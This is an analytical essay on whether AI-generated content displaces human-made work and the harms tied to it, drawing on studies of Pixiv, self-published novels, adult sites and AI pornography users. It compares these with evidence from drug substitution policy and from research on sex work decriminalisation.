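How much human work AI displaces also depends on prices. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) modelled a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside an AI trained on both. If the platform pays nothing for the training data, it must ensure that the weaker creator keeps making sales, or she will leave and take her work with her. If it has to share AI revenue with the creators, her share is enough to keep her there. The platform then raises the price of human work, and the weaker creator sells nothing. The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases. This result is theoretical, but it shows why a displacement rate measured on one platform may not hold on another that uses the same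 AI.

### Novels: more books and less money for each

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels, mostly romance, fantasy and crime, that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran each book's full text through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and matched the results to daily sales. None of the books included a statement on whether it contained AI text. They counted a book as substantially AI-written if Pangram flagged more than 25% of its text.

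These AI-heavy books made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue around their launch. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and earned 72.5% of revenue. The remaining books had a little AI text and sold roughly in proportion to their share of titles. The AI-heavy share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Some AI-heavy books sold very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 in a year from 80,431 sales.

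Over the same period, the number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Part of this is because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. It held three months of new releases in the first quarter and more than three years of them by 2026. Even without AI, the number of books would have risen steeply, and average revenue per book would have fallen as older titles stopped selling.

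A fairer comparison uses each book's sales before release and in its first 90 days. From 2023 to 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived last and is least common, and where these books earned 35% more. The drop in earnings for human-written books suggests that the overall average did not fall only because many weak AI books joined the list.

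Readers can spend more in total while each author earns less. In an invented example, 100 human-written books earn $1,000 each one year, or $100,000 in total. Two years later, 300 human-written books earn $600 each and 100 AI-written books earn $300 each, or $210,000 in total. The market has more than doubled, and human authors as a group earn $80,000 more, but the average human-written book earns 40% less. These totals don't show how much of the AI books' $30,000 would otherwise have gone to human authors. If none of it would have, AI only expanded the market. If all of it would have, every AI sale replaced a human one, and the other changes have other causes.

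Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational. They could not observe the same market with and without AI, and genres differ in many ways besides exposure to AI. Most of the new titles contained no AI text, so human authors also faced more competition from one another. Earnings rose for every group of books in 2024 before falling in 2025, which does not fit a steady effect of AI. The human-written group may also have changed, because a successful author who starts using AI leaves it, and the average for the remaining authors drops even if none of them has lost readers.

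Evidence from Amazon's Kindle Unlimited fits direct competition better. Subscribers can borrow any number of participating books for a fixed fee, so new books there compete more for reading time than for money. In genres with more participating titles, human-written books' lead over AI-heavy ones in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Subscribers to adult sites also pay a fixed price for much of what they watch, so time may limit their viewing more than money does.

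### The argument that most AI output replaces nothing

Making one more picture or story with AI costs very little, so people make many that they would never have drawn, written or bought. If someone generates fifty images of a dragon, probably no illustrator has lost even one commission. On this argument, a count of AI output is almost useless for estimating displacement, and the true rate is close to zero.

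Evidence from Pixiv partly supports the argument. People who joined after the launch posted 89.5% of the AI-generated work there, and few established artists switched tools. The average newcomer who posted mostly AI illustrations uploaded 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. Most of the AI-generated work came from people who had not been posting art on Pixiv, so it did not replace their own work there. In the novel study, 287 of the 385 authors who kept releasing AI-heavy books published more each month than before. The researchers also left out titles with almost no sales, which could have displaced little.

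But the argument is about makers, and the displacement rate also depends on audiences. A newcomer who has never drawn anything can still take a viewer from someone who has. The lost bookmarks on Pixiv suggest that this happened, because people who spend time on free pictures have less time for others.

A product with a low average displacement rate can also have a large total effect. Suppose people generate a million adult images, of which 50,000 each replace one older image and the rest replace nothing. The displacement rate is only 0.05. If an average replaced image did 50 times as much harm as a new one, the break-even rate would be 0.02 and the product would reduce total harm. If it did only five times as much, the break-even rate would be 0.2 and the product would increase total harm. Market expansion therefore does not by itself refute a displacement claim, but it reduces the credit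 for displaced harm and makes the ratio of harms matter more.

The displacement rate also depends on what the assessor counts. Measuring viewing time instead of the number of files made raises the rate because it leaves out images that nobody looks at. That is reasonable when unviewed files are harmless, but a sexual image of a real colleague can hurt her even if its maker opens it only once, so such images need a separate count.

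People who worry about artists' livelihoods tend to stress replacement, while people who reject displacement credits tend to stress expansion. Both arguments must account for the same evidence. Someone who cites the Pixiv results to show that AI discourages human illustrators also accepts that synthetic content can reduce production of the content it competes with. They can still reject the credit because drawing hurts nobody, or because coercive producers may respond differently from illustrators.

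### What adult sites allow

Subscription sites where performers sell pictures and videos directly to fans have set different rules on AI. In 2025, OnlyFans accepted AI-generated material only if it was labelled and showed the account's verified creator. Fanvue also accepted labelled accounts for invented people. Fansly had allowed AI material but banned photorealistic versions in mid-2025.

These rules affect what AI can replace. Under OnlyFans's rule, a performer can use AI to sell more pictures of herself, which might replace some of her photo shoots, but an invented woman cannot take her place. On Fanvue, invented women compete with real performers for the same subscriptions. A ban like Fansly's may send both sellers and customers to another site.

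Differences like these could help researchers, as the partial ban helped Goldberg and Lam. A researcher could compare human performers' earnings on Fansly and on its rivals before and after the prohibition. If their earnings on Fansly rose relative to the others, some customers had presumably been buying AI material instead of theirs. The comparison would need to allow for performers who sell on several sites.

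The sites' revenue figures alone cannot show whether AI-generated content replaces human work or adds to it. If Fanvue published what its AI-generated performers earn, the total would combine money from subscribers who had left a real performer, subscribers who paid for both, and people who had never subscribed to anyone. A company also has an interest in presenting those earnings as growth when it wants investors and as replacement when it wants lenient regulation.

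Even a perfect estimate of switching on these sites would mostly concern performers who sell their own work, not coerced ones.

### What users of AI pornography report

*Prevalence of AI-Supported Sexual Activities Among Adults in Germany* (Döring, Mikhailova and Mohseni, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 2,658 adults aged 18 to 75. In the previous twelve months, 20.2% had viewed AI-generated pornography and 11.3% had made some. Among those aged 18 to 39, the figures were 36.1% and 27.6%. Men were almost three times as likely as women to have viewed it (29.8% against 10.5%).

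Use of AI pornography was therefore not rare, though the survey may overstate it. Respondents came from an online panel of people who had signed up to take surveys for small payments, and only 5.6% of those invited opened this one. Döring and colleagues warn that such panels may attract people who are comfortable with new technology and with disclosing sensitive information. The headline figures also count someone who looked once in the year the same as a daily user.

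The survey does not report whether respondents watched less of anything else, so the 20.2% figure does not distinguish men who replaced all their previous viewing from men who added AI images to an unchanged habit. Viewers gave AI pornography an average satisfaction score of 3.40 out of 5, the lowest of the six sexual uses of AI in the survey, while people who made their own gave it 3.65. The gap is small, but it fits the idea that people value AI more for making exactly what they want than for watching what others have made.

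Users' own accounts contain signs of both replacement and addition. *Experiences with AI-Generated Pornography* (Döring, Le and Miller, 2025) analysed 390 Reddit posts that described experiences of AI pornography or opinions about it, but only 14 (3.6%) dealt with the writer's own use. One woman wrote that she now much preferred erotic chatbots to traditional pornographic images and videos, which suggests replacement. Another user had once spent half an hour looking for the right video and could now get the preferred images in seconds, but kept going back and described the habit as addictive. For that person, AI may have replaced much of the older video and still increased total consumption.

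Some Reddit posters welcomed AI-generated performers as a possible alternative to exploiting real ones. The displacement claim rests on the same hope, but Döring and colleagues recorded it as a moral opinion and did not test whether anyone's viewing had changed. Reddit posts are also a poor sample for such a test, because people post when something delights or upsets them, and few post to say that their habits haven't changed.

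Other research that Döring and colleagues describe suggests that synthetic material was still an imperfect substitute. In one experiment, people preferred real erotic photographs to AI-generated ones. A review of 36 websites for generating pornography found that 80.6% could make still images but only 41.7% could make video, the form in which the coerced performer in the opening example appears. Both findings predate the current generation of tools, so they are better evidence about early users than about present ones.

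Nearly two-fifths of the Reddit posts concerned deepfakes, often of the maker's girlfriend, sister-in-law or colleagues. Commercial pornography had not offered these makers videos of women they knew, so much of this use is likely to be market expansion, and it creates new victims. Deepfake software also commonly places a face on existing pornographic footage. If makers seek out more of that footage as a result, the displacement rate is negative.

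### From lost viewers to less filming

These studies could help estimate a displacement rate for exploitative filming, but none of them measured that rate directly.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What an assessor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Uploads and bookmarks, relative to comics | Whether people who profit from coercion respond to lost attention as illustrators do |
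| Goldberg and Lam | Images on sale and buyers' choices | Whether adult viewers choose one product or watch both |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Sales and revenue per book | Whether lower revenue per title leads to fewer titles |
| Döring and colleagues (survey) | Share of adults who used AI pornography | What those adults stopped watching, if anything |
| Döring and colleagues (Reddit) | Topics that posters raised | How common switching is among all users |

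Falling revenue may not lead directly to less production. In the book market, human authors released many new novels even as the typical novel earned less. A coercive producer might film fewer videos if each one earns less, but one who needs a fixed income might film more to make up the difference.

The surveys also leave open whether users gave up coerced material or video made by willing performers.

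Each of these gaps reduces the credit further. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all synthetic hours replace older video, that a tenth of the replaced hours are coerced material, and that producers cut coerced filming by only half as much as its audience falls. Each synthetic hour then prevents the filming behind 0.025 hours of coerced viewing (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5). Counting only this benefit, the product prevents as much harm as it causes if the filming behind an hour of coerced viewing does 40 times as much harm as a synthetic hour. If every replaced hour were coerced, the result would be 0.25 hours and the required ratio would be 4. The studies of pictures and books bear mainly on the first of the three fractions. The other two depend on who makes exploitative material and why, which surveys of viewers cannot reveal.

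## Is the substitute less harmful? Evidence from drug policy

Even if AI-generated adult video replaces some coerced material, nobody has measured whether its harms are smaller than those it removes. Drug researchers have made the same comparison for decades with several substitutes, and they can count deaths, which are easier to observe than coercion. One substitute roughly halved the death rate of people who switched to it. In other cases, users switched to something deadlier.

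### Methadone and buprenorphine

Methadone and buprenorphine are opioids, like heroin, morphine and oxycodone. Doctors prescribe them to people dependent on other opioids, a practice called opioid agonist treatment. One dose holds off withdrawal for about a day, and its strength is known, unlike that of street heroin. Many clinics also watch patients take it. The patient still depends on an opioid, so this is *harm reduction*, a policy that makes an activity less harmful without requiring people to stop.

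*Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality* (Santo, Clark and colleagues, 2021) combined 36 cohort studies of 749,634 people with opioid dependence. The death rate during treatment was 0.47 times the rate outside it (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.53), and the ratio for deaths from drugs was 0.41. An earlier review, *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment*, reports absolute rates. Among 122,885 methadone patients, there were 11.3 deaths per 1,000 people per year in treatment and 36.1 out of it.

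But people do not enter or leave treatment at random. Someone whose life is falling apart may stop going to the clinic and then die of something the clinic could not have prevented. Santo and colleagues found that the rate of death from cancer was also lower during treatment, at 0.72 times the rate outside it, although methadone does not treat cancer. Patients in treatment may see doctors more often, but some of the gap probably reflects who stays.

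Randomised trials would avoid this problem, but the 15 that Santo and colleagues found had only 3,852 participants in total. At the death rates above, a year-long trial of average size could be expected to have about five deaths in its untreated half and one or two in its treated half, too few to show much about the treatment's effect on mortality. Still, the gap in drug deaths is far wider than the gap in cancer deaths. *Mortality and Causes of Death*, a recent study of a national treatment cohort, also describes the treatment as the standard of care.

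Clinics also have an advantage over sellers of AI pictures and novels because they admit people who are already dependent. Few patients would otherwise have taken no opioid, so market expansion inside the clinic is close to zero.

The harm that treatment displaces varies from patient to patient. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* cites an estimate that 8.6% of people who survive an opioid overdose die within a year, more than twice the rate for methadone patients out of treatment. A clinic that recruits overdose survivors probably prevents more deaths per patient than one that recruits people at lower risk.

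### How long patients have to stay

Santo and colleagues found that death rates in the first four weeks on methadone were about twice as high as later in treatment, though they did not find this for buprenorphine. In the four weeks after patients stopped treatment, the death rate was six times the rate during treatment, and after that it was about 1.8 times the rate during treatment. People who stop taking an opioid lose their tolerance, so a dose of heroin that they once survived can kill them.

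We can make a rough calculation by treating these ratios as entirely causal and counting one week of settled treatment as one unit of risk. A methadone patient who quits after eight weeks accumulates 8 units in the first four weeks, 4 in the next four and 24 in the four weeks after quitting, or 36 in total. Someone who spent the same twelve weeks out of treatment would accumulate about 22.

| Weeks in treatment | Risk during treatment and the four weeks after | Risk over the same period without treatment |
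|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 22 |
| 26 | 54 | 54 |
| 52 | 80 | 101 |

On these figures, treatment saves lives only if the patient stays for about six months. The real threshold is probably lower, because some people leave treatment after relapsing, and the relapse would have endangered them anyway.

A safer substitute can do less good than a riskier one that people keep using. *Population-Level Health Benefits and Harms Associated With Buprenorphine/Naloxone vs Methadone* estimated that, in British Columbia, offering only buprenorphine with naloxone (a drug that blocks opioids) would lead to 1,602 more years of life lost than offering only methadone, with a credible interval of 549 to 3,249. The result depended more on how long patients stayed in treatment than on how often they died during it. The gap grew faster after 2016, when fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, spread through the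 illegal supply and made time out of treatment deadlier.

Fentanyl also casts some doubt on the older evidence. *Duration of Methadone and Buprenorphine-Naloxone Treatment* notes that most of that evidence comes from people who used heroin or prescription opioids, and that some patients and clinicians suspect the treatments work less well against fentanyl. An estimate of displaced harm can become outdated when the product being replaced changes, even if the substitute stays the same.

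### Leakage

Cohort studies of patients also miss most of what happens when other people take the medicine. In Finland, buprenorphine is both the main treatment drug and the most misused opioid. *Buprenorphine deaths confirmed by toxicology* (Mariottini, Häkkinen and colleagues, 2024) examined 570 deaths between 2018 and 2020 in which toxicologists found buprenorphine and there were signs of drug misuse. Only 10% of the dead, and fewer than 1% of those under 25, had received treatment in the previous year.

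A researcher who followed only current and recent patients would have missed about nine-tenths of these deaths. Buprenorphine may not have caused them, however, and the drug may have come from smugglers rather than clinics. The usual way to prevent diversion is supervised dosing. Another is long-acting buprenorphine injections, which American regulators authorised in 2017. *Medication transitions and predictors of illicit substance use during opioid agonist treatment* notes that these injections make supervised dispensing unnecessary. They also leave patients with no take-home doses to sell.

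### A safer pill and a rise in heroin deaths

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone pill that releases its dose over twelve hours. Users discovered that they could crush it and snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its American maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush. Someone who looked only at the pill would have expected this change to reduce deaths.

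In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) tested this by comparing states. Before 2010 the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, so the new pill affected some states more than others. High-misuse and low-misuse states had similar rates of heroin deaths until 2010, but from 2011 those deaths rose faster where misuse had been common. Alpert and colleagues estimated that each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, and that the new pill could explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% nationally, but this did not reduce total overdose deaths.

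In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found that heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, right after the reformulation. They sorted states into four groups by how much oxycodone they had received and how many heroin deaths they had before 2010. In three of the groups, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the reformulation. In states that were high on both measures, that growth did not slow. Whether the new pill saved lives seems to have depended on how easily its users could find heroin.

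Evans and colleagues concluded that, nationally, one heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. But their test supports only the weaker claim that one-for-one replacement cannot be ruled out.

They also noted that the total number of people misusing opioids or heroin had probably gone down. Deaths did not fall with it, because the minority who switched chose a far more dangerous drug. For example, if 100 people stop misusing pills, and 90 of them quit altogether while ten move to a drug ten times as deadly, the number of users falls by 90% but the number of deaths stays the same. Counting viewers could mislead someone assessing AI video in the same way, if most viewers moved to harmless material but a few began making sexual images of women they know.

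The reformulation of OxyContin looked neutral after three years but harmful after seven. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might still reduce the number of people who began misusing opioids, with benefits later on. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the data to 2017 and did not find that benefit. First-time admissions for opioid treatment had not fallen in the states more exposed to the reformulation. A state one standard deviation more exposed had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017, counting all drugs.

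The new pill may also have harmed people who used no drugs. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, used the same differences between states and linked the new pill to more drug arrests and more motor vehicle theft.

### Was OxyContin the cause?

Other researchers doubt that OxyContin mattered so much. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, added generic oxycodone, the closest alternative, to the analysis. They estimated 68% substitution from OxyContin to the generic. With the generic included, a state's earlier use of OxyContin no longer predicted its heroin deaths, while its use of the generic did. When they left the generic out, they reproduced the earlier result.

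Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia between 2005 and 2020. Most opioid pills shipped to the state were not OxyContin, and shipments peaked in the third quarter of 2011, a year after reformulated OxyContin appeared. A model in which the pattern of deaths changed after that peak fitted the data better than one in which it changed after the reformulation, by a modest 3 to 6 points on a scale where 2 counts as meaningful. Lundstrom and colleagues acknowledge that data from a single state with no comparison group cannot establish a cause. They also cite a study of insurance records that found no overall effect of the reformulation on overdoses.

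This dispute is mostly about which shortage moved people to heroin. Researchers on both sides think people switched when pills became scarce, and users' accounts support this. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 148 people in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin. Of the 134 who had started with prescription opioids, 111 had moved to heroin or fentanyl, and many described pills becoming scarce and expensive. The sample overstates how common switching was because it included only people who had used opioids in the past six months, which left out anyone who had quit.

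Zhang and Guth's result is still a warning that a researcher can credit or blame the wrong product when the closest alternative is missing from the data. An assessor who compared only AI video and coerced video could make this mistake, because many viewers would choose free amateur video before either.

Purdue's marketing shows how a true claim about a product can mislead. Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, describe how Purdue's Canadian company launched the new pill in 2012, as its patents were about to expire. Brochures called the pill "far safer", with a note in small print that nobody had yet established the clinical significance of the results. The pill was harder to inject, but the company could not tell doctors what people who had injected the old one would take instead.

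This history gives some support to people who want assessments to count displaced harm. A regulator who looked only at the harms of the old OxyContin had good reason to welcome its removal, but would have missed the harm from what people used instead. A ban on AI-generated adult video could go wrong in the same way.

### Fentanyl as a synthetic substitute

Fentanyl is the closest drug equivalent of a video that needs no performer, because chemists can make it without opium poppies. It could in principle displace the harms of growing them, including the funding of armed groups. But it is about 50 times as strong as heroin, according to Evans and colleagues, which makes it far easier to overdose on. Powell and Pacula describe how sellers first used it as a cheap filler in bags sold as heroin. By 2017, more than 70% of American deaths involving cocaine also involved a synthetic opioid. Any harm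 fentanyl prevented in poppy farming was small compared with the deaths it caused among users.

Many people who took fentanyl never chose it. Sellers switched to it because it was cheap. Adult sites could similarly mix AI-generated and filmed material without telling viewers, and the sites rather than the viewers would then decide how much filming the new material replaced.

### Prescribed hydromorphone in British Columbia

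In March 2020 British Columbia began letting doctors prescribe pharmaceutical opioids, mostly hydromorphone tablets, to people at risk from the illegal supply, an approach supporters call safer supply. Methadone patients often have to take their dose in front of a pharmacist, but most people on the new programme could take their tablets away.

Amanda Slaunwhite and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2024 on 5,882 people who received opioids or stimulants under the programme. Those who received opioids on at least one day were 61% less likely to die in the following week than similar people who did not, and those who received them on four or more days were 91% less likely. These are large effects, but they cover only one week, and people who manage to collect a prescription on four or more days may be more stable than those who don't.

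In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Hai Nguyen and colleagues compared British Columbia with other provinces. They found that hospital admissions for opioid overdose rose by about a third after the programme began, but found no clear change in deaths.

Both results could be right. A tablet may protect the person who receives the prescription and harm someone who buys it from them. Slaunwhite and colleagues followed recipients, so they could not count harm to buyers. Nguyen and colleagues included everyone in their figures, but they cannot fully separate the programme's effects from those of other changes in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the illegal supply.

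The political dispute was about those buyers. Some addiction doctors said that patients were selling their hydromorphone to buy fentanyl, and that some of the tablets were reaching teenagers. The provincial coroners' service said it had no indication that the prescribed supply was contributing to drug deaths. In a presentation leaked in February 2025, the health ministry acknowledged that people were diverting a significant share of the tablets. The province then announced that recipients would have to take their doses in front of a health professional, starting with new patients.

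Witnessed dosing should reduce leakage, but it also makes the programme harder to stay in. Hydromorphone wears off within hours, so a patient may need several visits a day. If the methadone evidence applies here, patients who drop out because of the extra visits could lose more than buyers gain from reduced leakage. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger, since it depends on how many tablets people were selling and how many patients leave.

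### Medical cannabis and a result that reversed

Marcus Bachhuber and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2014 that US states with medical cannabis laws had 24.8% lower opioid overdose death rates between 1999 and 2010 than states without them. The obvious explanation was that patients replaced painkillers with cannabis, which is much less likely to kill them.

Chelsea Shover and colleagues repeated the analysis with data up to 2017 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019. For the original years they found a similar result, with death rates 21% lower in states with medical cannabis laws. For the whole period, death rates in those states were 23% higher. They thought the link was probably spurious in both periods, because only about 2.5% of Americans used medical cannabis, too few to produce large effects in either direction. States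 that passed these laws early may have differed from the others in ways that also affected overdoses.

Neither group observed any patient switching from one drug to the other. Evidence about AI content could easily be just as indirect, for example if countries where AI-generated video spread quickly also reported less trafficking. Shover and colleagues' check on size would help in that case. If AI video made up 2% of viewing and replaced other video one for one, it could not plausibly explain a 25% fall in coerced filming.

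### Where AI-generated content differs

Clinics have admission rules, but anyone can use an AI video generator, including people who have never watched anything that hurt a performer, just as non-smokers can buy e-cigarettes. A company can hardly restrict its product to people who already watch coerced material, because nobody would sign up.

Supervision is easier for AI than for drug treatment in one respect. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can check every request and refuse to make an image of a real colleague, which costs much less than paying a nurse to watch a patient take a dose. These checks limit the harm the substitute does, but the company still can't tell whether the user has stopped watching other material. The company also loses this control once it publishes the model's weights or they leak, because people can then copy the model without limit, whereas a diverted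 tablet can be used only once.

Long follow-up may be impossible for AI-generated content. Powell and Pacula needed seven years of data to see the full effect of a change to one pill. AI generators change several times a year, so a seven-year study would describe software no longer in use. Stopping is probably less risky, though. A viewer who gives up AI video does not lose a physical tolerance, so a rise in deaths like the sixfold jump after people stop methadone is unlikely.

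The drug analogy is weakest on who gets hurt. A patient who moves from heroin to methadone is protecting their own life, which is a strong reason to switch and to stay. Switching from coerced video to AI video protects a stranger, so the viewer needs another motive, such as price, convenience or conscience. Researchers can also find out whether methadone helped by following the patient, but they would learn nothing about the performer by following the viewer. Some critics reject the comparison with drugs altogether when the material is sexual images of children.

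Drug researchers can also mostly avoid asking whether sparing one person harm makes up for harming another, because the patient who takes on the risks of methadone is the same person who avoids the risks of heroin. Diverted tablets are the exception, because people other than the patient take them, and they caused the most heated argument in British Columbia. The same question almost always arises with AI-generated adult content.

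## Is what disappears a harm? Evidence from sex work and pornography

A heroin user who moves to methadone gives up a drug that nearly everyone agrees is dangerous. People disagree more about adult video, and about commercial sex in general. Some think nearly all of it injures the person who sells it. Others think most of it is work, and that bad laws and employers make it dangerous. An assessor's choice between these views can determine whether the displacement credit is large or very small, even if everyone agrees on how much filming a synthetic substitute displaces.

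Most of the useful evidence comes from prostitution, where sudden changes in law and advertising have let researchers compare places and periods. This evidence applies only partly to pornography, because someone who sells sex in person is often alone with a stranger, while a film performer usually works in front of other people but leaves a recording that may circulate for decades.

### Exploitation or work

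Both positions appear in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, a study of online sex advertising by Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2021). Toni Van Pelt, then president of the National Organization for Women, told the Washington, D.C., council in 2019 that prostitution "is a form of gender-based violence". Van Pelt's successor, Christian Nunes, said the wrong comes from an imbalance of power between a person who sells sex to meet economic needs and one who buys it for gratification. The Sex Worker Outreach Project, by contrast, calls sex work "a form of emotional and physical labor" and counts adult film and webcam performance as sex work.

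The main disagreement is about whether needing the money makes consent invalid. Some argue that a woman who would refuse if she had savings has not freely agreed. Critics usually reply that most people would leave their jobs if they had enough savings, and that consent depends on whether she can turn down a customer, refuse a particular act, or quit. They acknowledge that sex workers suffer violence, but blame working conditions, which governments and employers can change.

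Suppose a synthetic substitute prevents the filming of 100 scenes, five of which would have involved a coerced performer, and that each coerced scene does 50 points of harm. An assessor who thinks the other 95 scenes also exploit their performers, at 10 points per scene, credits the product with preventing 1,200 points of harm. An assessor who regards those 95 scenes as work, and counts the lost pay as 2 points of harm per scene, subtracts 190 points for the lost jobs from the 250 for the coerced scenes and credits the product with a net 60. The two estimates differ by a factor of 20 even though the assessors agree on every fact about filming.

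People who hold the exploitation view may still oppose synthetic material. Many of them also object to what pornography teaches men about women, and an AI-generated video could teach the same thing. They might give the video a lot of credit for displacing exploitation and still judge that it causes more harm than it prevents.

Both sides condemn force, fraud and the use of children. American law defines sex trafficking in nearly those terms, as commercial sex induced by force, fraud or coercion, or involving a person under 18. An assessor who wanted both sides to accept the credit for displaced harm might count only material involving such abuses, but would need to know how much of it exists.

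### How common is coercion?

The best-known global estimate comes from the International Labour Organization, the human rights group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration. In 2022 they estimated that 6.3 million people, including 1.7 million children, were in forced commercial sexual exploitation on any given day in 2021. They based this on household surveys of forced labour and records of trafficking victims. The estimate can't be used to calculate what share of people who sell sex are forced to, because nobody has a reliable count of those who do so willingly. It also doesn't count pornography separately.

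Survey estimates of violence against people who sell sex depend heavily on whom the researchers reach. Bisschop, Kastoryano and van der Klaauw (2017), in *Street Prostitution Zones and Crime*, cite Dutch research in which almost half the women in the sex industry had experienced assault, sexual abuse or other violence. A client was responsible in 47% of those cases and a current or former pimp in 37%. Cunningham and Shah (2014), in the working paper *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, cite a study in which clients had raped 68% of women in street prostitution. They warn that most research of this kind uses small samples of whoever was easiest to recruit. It also concentrates on the street, although up to 85% of American sex work happens indoors.

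These figures measure violence, and a woman who chose the work can still be raped while doing it. When Gillian Abel and colleagues surveyed 772 sex workers in New Zealand in 2006 and 2007, after the country had decriminalised the trade, about 4% said that someone had made them do it. The true share is probably higher, since people under someone else's control are the least likely to be able to answer a questionnaire. Samples recruited through shelters or on the street are likely to overstate it.

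Evidence about pornography is even thinner. The best-documented case is GirlsDoPorn, an American site whose operators told young women that their videos would go to private buyers overseas and then published them online. Twenty-two of the women won a civil judgment of almost $13 million in 2020, and a federal judge sentenced the site's owner, Michael Pratt, to 27 years in prison in 2025. The case shows that a popular commercial site can recruit women by fraud and that viewers may have no way to tell, but one case can't establish how common this is. In 2013, James Griffith and colleagues compared 177 pornography actresses with similar women and found no higher rate of childhood sexual abuse among the actresses. They did not measure coercion on set, and a sample of working actresses leaves out women who quit after a bad experience.

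Nobody has a usable figure for the share of adult video made under coercion. If only coerced scenes count as displaced harm, an assessor who assumes a 20% share will give AI-enabled content ten times as much credit as one who assumes 2%.

### Indoor prostitution in Rhode Island

Researchers know more about whether the conditions of sex work affect how dangerous it is. In 1980 Rhode Island legislators who wanted to clear street prostitution out of a Providence neighbourhood reduced the penalty so that cases would move through the courts faster. In the same amendment, they deleted the words that made the sale of sex itself a crime. Police went on arresting massage parlour workers under other provisions until 2003, when a judge's ruling effectively decriminalised indoor prostitution. The state made it illegal again in 2009.

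Cunningham and Shah compared Rhode Island with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states with similar earlier records. After the ruling, arrests of sex workers fell, advertising increased and the indoor market grew. If each sale of sex did a fixed amount of harm, harm should have grown too. In the published version (2018), they estimate that reported rapes fell by 30% and cases of gonorrhoea among women by more than 40%. The working paper estimates 824 fewer reported rapes from 2004 to 2009, or about 137 a year.

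They suggest several explanations. Owners of legal premises can invest in locks, cameras and guards. Workers who no longer fear arrest may report violent clients, and police officers lose the power to demand sex in exchange for leaving them alone. Police also have more time for other crimes. Finally, some men who would otherwise have committed rape may have paid for sex instead. Only this last explanation involves substitution, since the others would be improvements in safety or policing. The study could not separate the effects of these explanations.

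Lachapelle, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Decriminalization of Prostitution Reduce Rape and Sexually Transmitted Disease?*, object that the law changed in 1980, so Cunningham and Shah's analysis leaves out 23 years of legal indoor prostitution. This objection has limited force because Cunningham and Shah themselves describe the 1980 amendment, and a legal loophole affects a market only once police, lawyers and businesses act on it.

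Their objection about the starting year is more serious. Rhode Island recorded 39.3 rapes per 100,000 people in 2001, 36.9 in 2002, 49.9 in 2003 and 29.9 in 2004. The 2004 rate was 40% below the 2003 rate, but about 22% below the average for 2001 and 2002. The 2003 spike therefore explains some, but not all, of the fall in a simple before-and-after comparison. Lachapelle and colleagues plotted the data but did not rerun the statistical model, so they did not establish how much the spike affected its estimate. A Washington State University thesis, *Impacts of recriminalizing sex work* (2019), reproduced the fall in reported rape, but it also used 2003 as the date of decriminalisation, so it does not settle the matter either.

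Lachapelle and colleagues also found that chlamydia kept rising while gonorrhoea fell. A safer market should have reduced both, although wider screening can raise recorded chlamydia cases even when infections are stable.

People with opposite politics have criticised the study. A supporter of decriminalisation, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, called it "deeply flawed" in *No, Rhode Island Didn't 'Accidentally' Decriminalize Prostitution*. Donna Hughes (2026), who worked on the 2019 critique, told Rhode Island's legislature that organized criminals, landlords and lawyers had profited from the exploitation of women and girls in the state's sex businesses between 1980 and 2009. Her account and the study's main result could both be right, because Cunningham and Shah measured reported rape across the whole population but not trafficking. Fewer women may have reported rape while more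 were held in massage parlours.

### Legal street zones in the Netherlands

Between 1983 and 2004, nine Dutch cities opened a *tippelzone*, a street area, usually in an industrial district, where people could sell sex during fixed hours at night. The zones had supervisors, washing facilities, medical help and separate bays where women could stay with clients more safely. Bisschop and colleagues compared the 25 largest Dutch municipalities from 1994 to 2011, using differences in when zones opened and closed. Registered rape and sexual abuse fell by 30% to 40% in the first two years after a zone opened. The researchers found no evidence of a change in violent assault or illegal weapons, which makes it less likely that a general fall in crime explains the result.

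The reduction in sexual assaults lasted only in cities that required sellers to have a licence. Drug-related crime also fell by about 25% in those cities. Only seven zones opened during the years of the study, so a few unusual cities could strongly affect the averages. The police figures cover everyone in the city, not only people who sold sex. Because the zones combined legal tolerance with extra policing and medical care, the study can't show what legality alone would have done.

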